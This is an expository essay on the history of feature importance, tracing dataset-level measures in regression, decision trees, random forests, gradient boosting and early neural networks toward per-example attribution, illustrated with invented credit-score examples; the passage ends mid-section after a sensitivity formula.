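# How feature importance moved from whole datasets to single predictions

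## Importance over a dataset and attribution for one prediction

Feature importance measures how much each input matters to a predictive model. A bank that scores loan applications from income and payment history may want to know which of the two matters more. Dataset-level importance gives each input a single score across all the bank's applicants. A per-example attribution shows how much each input mattered for one applicant, so it can change from person to person.

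A common account of the field's history holds that researchers studied only dataset-level importance until about 2010. That account comes partly from *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), a machine-learning paper that proposed a way to explain single predictions. The paper describes the earlier neural-network literature as taking "solely an ensemble view", meaning a view of all the training examples at once, and allows one exception among classifiers, the decision tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes the milder claim that dataset-level scores for tree models were well studied, while explanations of their single predictions had received little attention. A single earlier method for explaining individual cases would refute the stronger claim, but the milder one could still be true if there were several. Testing the stronger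 claim against the record requires fixed definitions, because different authors use the same words for different quantities.

### Models, features and two units of analysis

A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. Each number in the list is a feature, such as a column of a table, a pixel, or a word in numerical form. If the model chooses among several classes, the output is its score for one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes an attribution as a second list of the same length that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the features.

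*Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) distinguishes dataset-level importance, which is one list of scores for the entire dataset, from per-example attribution, which gives each example its own list. The lists for two examples can differ. Both kinds of score depend on the dataset and the model, so a feature such as income has no importance independent of them.

Most papers use "global" for importance over a dataset and "local" for attribution on a single example. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) instead uses both terms for attribution on a single input. Its "local" attribution reflects how the output responds to small changes in the input, and its "global" attribution accounts for the output as a whole.

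Importance scores for a whole dataset also require the data to be aligned, meaning that each feature represents the same thing in every example. Tables are aligned because a given column always holds the same quantity, such as income. Brain scans are aligned once researchers have warped them onto a common template, a step called registration, so that a given voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) sits at the same anatomical place in every head. Holiday photographs are not aligned. The top left pixel may show sky in one and a dog's ear in the next, so an average score for that pixel would be of little use. A per-example attribution doesn't need alignment, because people interpret it alongside the example it explains.

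### Sensitivity and contribution

Apart from the choice between dataset and example, there is a choice about what to measure, and the two choices are independent.

Sensitivity is how much the output moves when a feature changes slightly. Take one applicant, raise her income a little, hold everything else fixed and see how far the score moves. If an increase of 0.01 in income raises the score by 0.02, the ratio is 2. As the step shrinks, the ratio settles on a value, which mathematicians call the derivative; it is the slope of the ground under one's feet, in the direction of more income. Repeating this for every feature gives a list of slopes, and that list is the gradient. The sign of each entry shows whether the output would rise or fall, and its size shows how steeply. (The explanation vector of Baehrens and colleagues is a gradient of this kind, with a class probability as the output.)

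A feature's contribution is the share of one output credited to that feature. It only makes sense relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or an average case from which the difference is measured.

An invented credit score shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a bank computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × late payments

with income in tens of thousands of dollars a year and late payments as a count over the past year. Among its applicants, income has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 2. Late payments have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

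A feature's importance over the dataset can be measured by multiplying its coefficient by its standard deviation. Income gets 2 × 2 = 4 and late payments get 3 × 1 = 3, so income matters more by this measure: a typical difference in income changes the score more than a typical difference in late payments does. Comparing the coefficients alone would rank late payments first, 3 against 2, but coefficients depend on the units. If the bank recorded income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the income coefficient would drop to 0.2 even though nobody's score would change.

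Correlation between features weakens that ranking. The statistician Grömping notes that relative importance in linear regression has a simple, unique answer if the features are uncorrelated, but that in observational data they typically are correlated. In the example, uncorrelated features give the scores a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 16 + 9 = 25, of which income accounts for 64 per cent. If people with higher incomes also pay late less often, with a correlation of −0.5, the variance rises to 37. The extra 12 comes from the two features moving together, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

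Now take two applicants. Applicant A has an income of 3 and one late payment, and scores 3. Applicant B has an income of 5 and four late payments, and scores −2. An applicant with average values scores 7, so A falls 4 points short of the average and B falls 9 short. In a linear model the contribution of a feature, measured from the average, is its coefficient times the distance of the applicant's value from the mean. (*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives this formula as the linear case of SHAP, a widely used attribution method that borrows a rule for sharing out winnings from cooperative game theory.)

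| | Income | Late payments | Score | Sensitivity to income | Sensitivity to late payments | Contribution of income | Contribution of late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Applicant B | 5 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −9 |

Applicant A loses 4 points through income and none through late payments. Applicant B loses 9 points through late payments and none through income, although income is the more important feature over the dataset. Because the model is linear, its sensitivities are the same for every applicant, while the contributions vary from person to person.

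A linear model's sensitivities are the same for every input, so explaining an individual prediction requires looking at contributions. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the same point about language models: a model can be sensitive to a word, but whether the word was important for a prediction depends on the actual input. (They call contribution "saliency", which is confusing because many saliency maps plot sensitivity.) They also give an example of one measurement that applies to both single predictions and datasets. The change in a model's output when a word is deleted from a sentence is an attribution for that sentence, and the average change over many sentences is the word's importance on a dataset.

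Averaging signed contributions does not work in the credit example, because distances from the mean average to zero over all applicants. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to average the absolute values instead.

### What the baseline does

A's income lowered the score by 4 points relative to the average applicant but raised it by 2 × 3 = 6 points relative to an applicant with no income and no late payments, and both figures are correct. The zero baseline is common, and people often use it without having chosen it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular method, gives coefficient times value on a linear model. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*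 points out that those products add up to the score minus the model's constant term, and that the implicit baseline is an input with no features.

An average baseline is no more neutral than a zero baseline, because someone has to choose which people to average. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives the example of a linear credit score, 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings, for a person with wages of 40 and savings of 35. Compared with all borrowers, the person's wages contribute positively and savings negatively. Compared only with borrowers who repaid their loans, the same person gets different contributions from the same formula, and the paper finds the advice from this comparison more useful. This seems right for a rejected applicant, who presumably wants to know how she differs from the people the bank is willing to lend to. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no attribution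 method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the baseline.

In a nonlinear model, a feature can also contribute a lot to the output even when the output is not sensitive to it. The Google post gives the example of min(x, 5), which equals x up to 5 and stays at 5 after that. At x = 8 the slope is zero, but relative to a baseline of 0 the feature has contributed all 5 points of the output. B's income is the opposite case, with a sensitivity of 2 and a contribution of 0.

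Usually nobody can check which scores are right, because nobody knows the true function. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are the textbook example of chaotic, weather-like behaviour. Because the equations are known, they could compute reference sensitivities and contributions directly from the physics. They found that the families of methods measure different things and do not converge on one true explanation. The network's explanations could also differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. Lorenz-63 is a toy system with only three variables, which is also why the comparison was possible.

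### When features interact

In the linear score, a late payment costs 3 points whoever misses it. An interaction is a case in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and one product term is enough to create it:

score = 2 × income − 3 × late payments + 0.5 × income × late payments

The slope for late payments is now −3 + 0.5 × income, and the slope for income is 2 + 0.5 × late payments, so the sensitivities also differ from person to person. One more late payment lowers the score by 1.5 points for A, whose income is 3, and by 0.5 points for B, whose income is 5. The sensitivity to income is 2.5 for A and 4 for B.

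An average slope can hide large differences between applicants. The slope for late payments is a linear function of income, so its average over all applicants equals its value at the mean income of 5, which is −0.5. This makes late payments look almost irrelevant. But for an applicant with an income of 9 the slope is +1.5, which means that the bank rewards its richer customers for paying late. The average hides this fault in the model because positive and negative slopes cancel. Baehrens and colleagues gave such cancellation as a reason to explain single predictions.

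Contributions also get harder to assign when features interact. An applicant with an income of 3 and four late payments scores 0, while an applicant with the mean income of 5 and the mean of one late payment scores 9.5. Lowering income alone from 5 to 3 costs 5 points, and raising late payments alone from 1 to 4 costs 1.5. These account for 6.5 of the 9.5-point gap. The remaining 3 points arise only when both changes happen, so they belong to neither feature on its own. The game-theoretic rule behind SHAP splits them equally here, which gives −6.5 for income and −3 for late payments. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but the model doesn't determine it.

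### Three purposes of a score

People want importance scores for at least three purposes, and a score that suits one of them may be useless for another.

One purpose is choosing inputs. A hospital may want to know which blood tests it can stop paying for without making its risk model worse. This calls for a dataset-level score, since the model either includes a test for every patient or leaves it out for all of them. The score should measure lost accuracy, so a common choice is permutation importance, the rise in a model's error from shuffling one feature's values among the examples. Redundancy also counts against a feature. If two tests carry nearly the same information, the hospital can drop either one, however much the current model relies on both.

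Another purpose is to learn about a population. A researcher may want to know what predicts default among borrowers in general, and use the model only as an instrument. *Regional Explanations* (2026), following an earlier statistical framework, defines a variable's population-level importance as the drop in the best achievable predictiveness when the variable is unavailable. This definition compares the best model with the variable to the best model without it, so the quirks of any particular model don't affect the result. If creditworthiness followed the linear score above and the features were uncorrelated, losing income would add 16 to the average squared error and losing late payments would add 9. With the correlation of −0.5, these losses would add only 12 and 6.75 to the error of the best linear predictor, because each feature can partly substitute for the other.

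The remaining purpose is to explain one decision. Okeson and colleagues give the examples of a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis and a loan applicant who wants to understand a predicted chance of repayment. No dataset-level ranking can do this reliably. If a bank told applicant B that income is its most important factor, the statement would be true across its customers but would mislead B about B's own prediction. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports that dataset-level scores did significantly worse on many benchmark measures when used in place of explanations of single predictions. The paper was introducing its own per-example method, which could have biased this result, but the two applicants show why one would expect it.

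Learning about a population and explaining a decision can call for different scores, even when both use scores for single examples. Suppose a bank's model ignores postcodes in a city where postcode is correlated with income. Someone studying who repays loans in that city should give postcode some credit, but an explanation for a rejected applicant should leave it out, because moving house would not change her score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of the game-theoretic scores. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to their correlations, and it was better at showing loan applicants how to change the model's prediction. The observational version takes the correlations into account. On biological data, with a sparse model that kept only a few of many related features, it recovered more of the features that mattered. Changing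 the model brought some of the same improvement, since the interventional scores also recovered more of these features when the model itself spread weight over correlated features.

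## Regression, decision trees and random forests, to 2003

Statisticians were arguing about how to divide credit among correlated features decades before SHAP. They worked mostly with linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The weights, or coefficients, minimize the sum of squared prediction errors over the dataset. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) traces the argument back to a 1968 review by Darlington, who already had several measures to compare. These measures give different results only when features are correlated.

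### Coefficients and lost variance

The most familiar measure is the standardised coefficient:

standardised coefficient = coefficient × standard deviation of the feature ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

The standardized coefficient is the number of standard deviations the predicted outcome changes when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay fixed. The earlier ranking of income and late payments used the same quantity without dividing by the outcome's standard deviation.

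This measure is closely related to the contributions of single applicants. Squaring income's contribution for each applicant, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives the size of income's coefficient times income's standard deviation. Both the coefficient and the standard deviation combine data from all applicants, so the measure doesn't show any single applicant's contribution.

*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) describes an alternative from a 1982 book by Achen, which multiplies the coefficient by the feature's mean instead of its spread. Achen called the result level importance. It is the feature's contribution for an average case, measured from a baseline of zero. Achen thought researchers were seldom interested in what the standardised coefficient measures, even though they reported it widely.

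Another approach is to remove a feature, fit the regression again and see how much worse it does. The yardstick is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the outcome from its mean)

Darlington defined a feature's "usefulness" as the fall in R² when the feature is removed and the regression is refitted. Ranking features by the size of their t-statistics, which standard regression printouts include, gives the same order. Usefulness compares the two models only after summing each one's squared errors over all examples, so it doesn't show how much a feature mattered for any single example.

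A small invented case shows how the standardised coefficient and the fall in R² can disagree. Suppose a bank gives each past borrower a repayment rating, and that the rating follows

rating = 3 × income + 1 × savings − 2 × late payments + noise

with all three features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, and late payments are uncorrelated with both. With a noise variance of 1.2, the variance of the rating is 20, and the model explains 94 per cent of it.

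| | Income | Savings | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.45 | |
| R² lost when the feature is dropped | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| R² gained, averaged over all orderings | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Income ranks first by coefficient, but late payments rank first by lost R². The income coefficient describes a change in income with savings held fixed. If the bank drops income and fits the model again, the coefficient on savings rises from 1 to 3.4, because savings is correlated with income and now partly stands in for it. The model loses only the part of income that savings can't predict. That part has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the loss is 3² × 0.36 = 3.24 out of 20. No other feature carries any information about late payments, so dropping them loses the full 2² = 4.

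The losses also add up to only 0.38, although the model explains 0.94 of the variance. Most of the difference is variance that either income or savings could explain, so dropping only one of them doesn't reveal it. The problem is worst when two features are perfectly correlated, because dropping either one doesn't reduce the variance explained, and both look worthless.

### Averaging over orderings

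Many users of regression wanted shares that add up to R². In 1960 Hoffman proposed multiplying each standardised coefficient by the feature's own correlation with the outcome. In the bank's case this gives 0.57, 0.17 and 0.20, which add up to the R² of 0.94. But if the coefficient of savings were −1 instead of 1, its share would be negative, since people with large savings would still tend to have good ratings because of their incomes. Pratt defended the method in 1987 with a set of axioms. Grömping and most other writers on the subject reject it because of the negative shares.

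One could also add the features one at a time and credit each with the rise in R² when it enters. These gains always add up to the full R² and are never negative, but they depend on the order. Income gains 0.72 if it enters before savings and 0.16 if it enters after. Savings gains 0.58 before income and 0.02 after. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed computing the gains for every possible order and averaging them:

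share of feature j = average, over all orderings, of [R² with j and the features before it − R² with only the features before it]

As the last row of the table shows, late payments get 0.20 in every order, while income and savings each get part of their shared contribution.

The averaging took a lot of computation. Ten features have more than 3.6 million orderings, although a feature's gain depends only on which features came before it, which leaves 512 cases to work out for each feature. The method was also developed more than once. Chevan and Sutherland generalised it in 1991 as hierarchical partitioning, Budescu's dominance analysis of 1993 assigns the same shares, and Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at it again from game theory in 2001. Stufken had already pointed out in 1992 that the shares are Shapley values, which come from a rule for dividing winnings among players. SHAP later applied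 the same rule to single predictions. In the regression version, the features are the players and the explained variance is the winnings. Because R² is a total over the whole dataset, the shares don't show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction.

One objection is that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still get a share. In the bank's case, savings would get credit for its correlation with income even if its coefficient were zero. For prediction this looks wrong, because the model does just as well without savings. Grömping replies that for questions about causes, the right share depends on where the correlation comes from. If a feature affects the outcome only through the other features, its coefficient is zero but its influence is real. If the other features affect it instead, it may have no influence at all. Both situations can produce the same regression, so choosing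 the right share requires knowledge of the causes.

How much the choice of measure matters varies. Grömping compared the measures on historical data from 182 Swiss provinces, with a fertility index as the outcome and five features, including education and army examination results. She set aside the gains in a single fixed order. Education ranked first on all the other measures, and examination results ranked second on most, though their share differed greatly between measures. She concludes that the measures still lack a convincing theoretical basis but are useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. In the 2023 version of her software package, *relaimpo*, she nevertheless recommends the average over orderings.

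### Decision trees

A regression model has an equation that people can read. Grömping suggests that machine-learning researchers developed importance scores mainly because many of their models had no readable equation, and a score gave some idea of what drove the predictions.

A decision tree is an early and fairly readable case. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, and the answers lead every example to an end point with a prediction. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone set out the standard method for growing such trees in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984). At each point, or node, the training procedure looks for the question that best separates the outcomes. For two classes, a common measure of how mixed a node is, its Gini impurity, is

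impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the proportion of examples in one of the classes. It is 0 if all the examples belong to one class and 0.5 if they divide evenly.

In a group of ten borrowers, five of whom defaulted, the impurity is 0.5. A question about late payments splits them into a group of four, all defaulters, and a group of six with one defaulter. The impurities of these groups are 0 and 0.28, and their average, weighted by the number of borrowers, is 0.17. The drop of 0.33 counts toward the importance of late payments. If a question about income then separates the last defaulter from the other five, the remaining 0.17 counts toward the importance of income. A feature's importance is the sum of its drops over the whole tree. When the outcome is a number, the drop in squared error replaces the drop in impurity.

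At each question in the tree, a proportion on either side replaces the borrowers' individual outcomes. But anyone can still follow any borrower's path through the tree, which is presumably why Baehrens and colleagues made an exception for decision trees.

Correlated features cause a different problem in trees than in regression. If income and savings separate the borrowers almost equally well, the tree uses whichever is slightly better and gives it all the credit. The other may get nothing, since little remains for it to separate. The 1984 book dealt with this through surrogate splits, which are questions about other features that divide the examples in nearly the same way. Crediting surrogates as well can reveal the importance of a feature the tree passed over. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, considers this less necessary for models made of many trees, since a feature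 not chosen in one tree may be chosen in another.

### Permutation importance in random forests

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, gave up the readability of a single tree for more accurate predictions. A random forest has many trees, each trained on a random sample of the examples, with only a random subset of the features available at each question. The forest predicts the class that the most trees predict. On a diabetes dataset, single trees misclassified 33.1 per cent of new examples and the forest 24.2 per cent. But Breiman admitted that a forest is "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

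His way of looking inside uses the examples that each tree happens not to have seen in training. These are the tree's out-of-bag examples, and every example is out of bag for about a third of the trees. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Grow a tree and collect its out-of-bag examples.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among those examples, leave everything else alone, run them down the tree and record the class it gives each of them.
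3. Do the same for every other feature, and then for every other tree.
4. For each example and each shuffled feature, count the votes of the trees for which the example was out of bag, and compare the winning class with the true one.
5. Work out the error rate over all examples for each shuffled feature. The importance is the percentage by which it exceeds the out-of-bag error rate with nothing shuffled.

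If a forest misclassifies 10 per cent of examples normally and 15 per cent when income is shuffled, income has an importance of 50 per cent. Before the last step, each example has its own result, showing whether the forest classifies it correctly with income shuffled. The last step combines these results into an error rate. Random forest software later offered scores for individual cases too.

Breiman tried the procedure on the diabetes data with 1,000 trees. He identifies the features only by number. Feature 2 was by far the most important, followed by 8 and then 6. To check the ranking, he grew new forests on selected features and averaged their test errors over 100 repetitions:

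| Features used | Test error |
|---|---|
| All | 23.1% |
| 2 only | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |

Feature 8 had ranked above feature 6, but adding feature 8 to a model that used only feature 2 hardly helped. Adding feature 6 instead closed about half of the gap in error to the full model. Breiman explains that feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2. (One sentence of the paper names feature 6 as the unhelpful one, which must be a slip, given the error rates.) If a dataset contained two identical features, a forest would use each about equally often, and shuffling either would increase the error by about the same amount, but adding one to a model that already had the other would not improve it.

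The same thing happens in the bank's regression. Shuffling a feature in a fixed linear model raises the average squared error by twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The increase is 18 for income, 2 for savings and 8 for late payments, the same order as the standardised coefficients. Dropping a feature and refitting raises the error by only 3.24, 0.36 and 4 respectively. So permutation importance measures how much this particular model relies on a feature, and someone who wants to know which measurements to stop paying for would need to refit the model, as Breiman did.

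His other example was a dataset of 435 members of the US Congress, with their votes on 16 issues as the features and their party as the class. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the error rate, and no other vote stood out in the same way. A forest grown on vote 4 alone had a test error of 4.3 per cent, about the same as with all 16 votes. Vote 4 was therefore enough to tell the parties apart, as its ranking suggested. Testing whether it was also necessary would require growing a forest on the other 15 votes, which might do nearly as well if several of them also followed party lines.

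Breiman called the approach "only a beginning", but he found that the relative sizes of the diabetes scores stayed fairly stable when he instead grew the forest by splitting on random combinations of three features.

### Friedman's relative influence and partial dependence

In the same year Friedman published gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to correct what the earlier ones got wrong. For a model F, he wanted the influence of a feature to be

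influence = √(average of (slope of F for the feature)² × variance of the feature)

Each slope in the average is the sensitivity at a single data point. Baehrens and colleagues later proposed this kind of per-example score as an explanation, but here it is only a step in computing the average.

Squaring the slopes prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. In the earlier credit score with an interaction, the slope for late payments averaged only −0.5, but Friedman's formula gives late payments an influence of about 1.1. Squaring also removes the sign, so the bank still couldn't tell from this number that it rewards its richest customers for paying late.

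The formula doesn't work directly on trees. Their predictions are constant within regions and jump between them, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. Friedman instead used the drop in squared error from the 1984 book, averaged over all the trees. He acknowledged that the argument for this was heuristic, and tested it on simulated data with as much noise as signal and ten features whose true coefficients ranged in size from 1 to 10. The ranking was right in all ten trials. With the strongest feature scaled to 100, the other scores were close to their true values. The feature that should have scored 90 got 90.3, and the one that should have scored 10 got 13.0. This was an easy test, because the target was linear and the features were uncorrelated and equally spread.

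For problems with several classes, Friedman computed a separate list of scores for each class, because features that help identify one class may not help much with another. These scores are more detailed than a single ranking, but each still covers the whole dataset.

A score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, or over what range it matters. Friedman's partial dependence plot is a curve that does. To draw it for income, set everyone's income to the same value, keep their other features as they are, compute all the predictions and average them. Then repeat with other values of income:

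partial dependence at income v = (1/N) × [F(v, other features of example 1) + … + F(v, other features of example N)]

Partial dependence averages N curves, one for each example, showing how that example's prediction would change with income. If a feature's effect adds to the effects of the others, all the curves have the same shape, and the average has that shape too. But if the features interact, the average can hide large differences between the curves. In the credit score with an interaction, the partial dependence on late payments is a single falling line, even though the lines for the richest customers rise.

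Friedman's two real datasets illustrate both situations. In the first, he predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 13 other questionnaire answers. Allowing interactions barely improved the predictions, so he used a model without any, and the plots described it completely. Predicted income rose with age up to the 45–54 group and fell after that. In the second, he predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. Gallium and zirconium were the most influential features, but the model's prediction hardly depended on either of them when the other was at its lowest. A plot for gallium alone averages over garnets for which it matters and garnets for which it doesn't. Friedman found the interaction by plotting the two features together, but such plots soon become impossible to draw for larger groups of features.

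He also considered averaging only over examples that actually have the chosen value. He preferred partial dependence because this alternative mixes a feature's own effect with the effects of correlated features. In the bank's regression, the partial dependence on savings has a slope of 1, the coefficient in the model. The average over people who actually have those savings has a slope of 3.4, because people with more savings also tend to have higher incomes. The same choice of average distinguishes the interventional and observational versions of SHAP.

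### Feature selection in 2003

By then many researchers wanted importance scores mainly to decide which features to keep. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) is the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* on this problem. Guyon and Elisseeff write that, as of 1997, few areas researchers had explored used more than 40 features. Most papers in the 2003 issue dealt with hundreds to tens of thousands. Studies of gene activity could have 6,000 to 60,000 measurements per patient but usually had fewer than 100 patients.

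"An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection" (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists three goals for variable selection: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. The first two concern choosing inputs, and the third concerns learning about a population. The paper does not list explaining a single prediction as a goal.

Filters are the simplest methods they review. A filter scores features before anyone trains the final model, often by their correlation with the outcome:

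r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Each sum runs over all the examples, so the first step already discards information about individual ones. The calculation is fast even with thousands of features, but a filter that scores features one at a time can miss those that are useful only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example with four clusters of points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. The two coordinates together determine the class almost perfectly, but a filter would discard both because neither is informative alone.

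Scoring features separately can also make useful features look redundant. Features are redundant only if they are perfectly correlated. When two features measure the same thing with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2 and separates the classes better than either does alone.

Wrappers avoid these mistakes by judging whole sets of features. They train the chosen model on one set, measure its performance on examples held back from training, and then try another set. The result is a single figure for all the held-back examples, which doesn't show what happened on any one of them. Because 40 features can form about a trillion sets, practical wrappers take shortcuts. Forward selection starts with no features and keeps adding the one that helps most, which for 40 features takes at most 820 rounds of training. Backward elimination starts with all the features and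 keeps removing the least promising one. These shortcuts can miss the best set, but they can also do better on new data than a thorough search, which has more opportunities to fit noise.

Embedded methods choose features during training. Decision trees do this whenever they pick a question. Other methods add a penalty that drives many coefficients to zero, or estimate how much the training objective would change if a feature were removed. Some estimate this change using derivatives of the objective, which is typically a total over all training examples, rather than derivatives of the output for one example.

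Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish relevant features from useful ones. A feature is relevant if it carries information about the outcome, and useful if it improves a predictor that already has the other features. Breiman's feature 8 was relevant but not very useful once the forest had feature 2. So ranking the relevant features and keeping the top ones is usually not the best way to build a predictor, though it may suit a biologist looking for every gene involved in a disease.

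They also offer a ten-point checklist for practitioners, but warn that its only nearly certain advice is to try the simplest things first. If the data may be "dirty", they advise using the top-ranked features to find individual examples that are outliers, then checking or discarding them.

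## Input importance in neural networks, 1989 to 2002

Researchers who trained neural networks were estimating the effect of removing a weight or an input more than a decade before Guyon and Elisseeff's review. A typical network of the time had one hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a squashing function such as tanh, which is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

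output = Σⱼ vⱼ × tanh(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × xᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. Unlike in a regression, no input has a coefficient of its own. Its effect passes through all the hidden units and depends on the values of the other inputs. A very small invented network for a bank shows the difficulty:

score = tanh(income + late payments) + tanh(income − late payments)

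Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from their means. Every weight is 1 except the weight between late payments and the second hidden unit, which is −1.

### The saliency of a weight

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to shrink a network that recognised handwritten zip-code digits, because a network with too many weights for its training data does badly on new examples. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error from deleting it. Deleting each weight and remeasuring the error would have taken too long, so they estimated the change from how the error curves around the trained weights.

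At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so its slope with respect to each weight is zero. The effect of a deletion then depends mainly on how sharply the error curves upward. If one also ignores higher-order terms and assumes that the effects of several deletions simply add up, the estimate for a weight u is

saliency = ½ × h × u²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to u. A small weight can therefore have a large saliency if the error curves sharply around it.

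Le Cun and colleagues computed the second derivative for each image of a digit, with a procedure much like the one that trains the network, and then averaged it over the training set. After averaging, a weight that matters only for unusual sevens may have the same saliency as one that matters a little for every digit.

They tested the method on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first. The saliency estimates were accurate for roughly the first 800 deletions. With retraining, the network performed almost as well on both training and test digits after losing 1,500 parameters, about 60 per cent of the total.

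They also plotted the saliencies of an earlier network with 10,000 parameters and found that they could remove a whole layer. Removing it raised the squared error on the test set by half, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. So a saliency based on squared error can be misleading if the user cares about the number of mistakes.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that the effects of deleting weights add up. If two weights have nearly the same function, deleting either one may increase the error only a little, while deleting both increases it a lot, as with correlated features in regression. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, a follow-up paper that proposed a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticises the earlier method for this assumption.

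In 1994 Cibas and colleagues used weight saliencies to choose inputs. Their method, Optimal Cell Damage, scores each input by adding up the saliencies of all the weights that leave it.

### Garson's products of weights

Garson proposed a simpler score in a 1991 magazine article, *Interpreting neural network connection weights*. It needs only the weights of the trained network. R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) describes the idea as tallying all the connections that lead from an input through the hidden layer to the output, and scaling the total relative to the other inputs. In the usual form of the formula,

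importance of input i = Σⱼ (|wᵢⱼ| ÷ Σₖ |wₖⱼ|) × (|vⱼ| ÷ Σₘ |vₘ|)

The first bracket is input i's share of the weights entering hidden unit j, and the second is that unit's share of the weights entering the output. The scores add up to 1. In the bank's network, income and late payments each have half the weight entering every hidden unit, so both get an importance of 0.5.

The formula uses no derivatives and no examples. The data affect the score only through training, so the formula can't produce a score for a single borrower. It also ignores how the inputs are distributed, so a hidden unit's weights would count even if its output were the same for every training case.

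The absolute values are a more obvious problem, because they discard the direction of each effect. In the bank's network, late payments raise one hidden unit and lower the other. An alternative, the connection weight approach, keeps the signs:

connection weight of input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × vⱼ

This gives income an importance of 2 and late payments an importance of 0. For borrowers close to the average, the zero is right, since tanh is nearly a straight line there and the network's score is about 2 × income. But for a borrower whose income is one standard deviation above the mean, the score falls from 1.52 to 0.96 when late payments rise from average to one standard deviation above it. Late payments therefore matter for this borrower, even though the connection weight method gives them an importance of 0.

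Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data with relationships they had set themselves, so they knew each variable's true importance. They compared the methods ecologists commonly used by measuring how similar each method's ranking of the variables was to the true one. The connection weight approach had an average similarity of 0.92, and the others ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Only the connection weight approach consistently ranked every variable correctly. Garson's method, the most popular in the ecological literature, did worst.

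Fischer (2015) argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological flaws. In his own simulation, he found Garson's method preferable to connection weights in every sample. His result and Olden's may be compatible, because signed products should do well when each input mostly pushes the output one way, and badly when an input has opposite effects through different hidden units, as in the bank's network. The 0.92 is good evidence for connection weights on data like Olden's, but it doesn't establish a general ranking of the methods.

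### Sensitivities over the training set

A derivative of the output takes account of both the signs and the examples. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an interim report to the US Office of Naval Research, appended a paper with Malinowski and Cloete that used such derivatives to find inputs a network could do without. For a network with the simple form above, the sensitivity to input i on example n is

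Sᵢ(n) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (slope of hidden unit j on example n) × vⱼ

If the output unit also has a squashing function, the result is multiplied by that unit's slope. Setting all the hidden slopes to 1 gives the connection weights. A trained network's weights are the same for every example, but the slopes differ because each example puts the hidden units at different points on their curves. Zurada pointed out that each training example therefore has its own set of sensitivities.

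Four borrowers show what happens in the bank's network:

| Income | Late payments | Score | Sensitivity to income | Sensitivity to late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.07 | −0.93 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.96 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.96 | 1.07 | −0.93 |

Each row is a per-example attribution, and it dates from 16 years before the explanation vectors of 2010. Zurada had no use for the rows themselves. He wanted to know which inputs to delete for every example, so he combined them in one of these ways:

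mean-square sensitivity = √[(1/N) × Σₙ Sᵢ(n)²]

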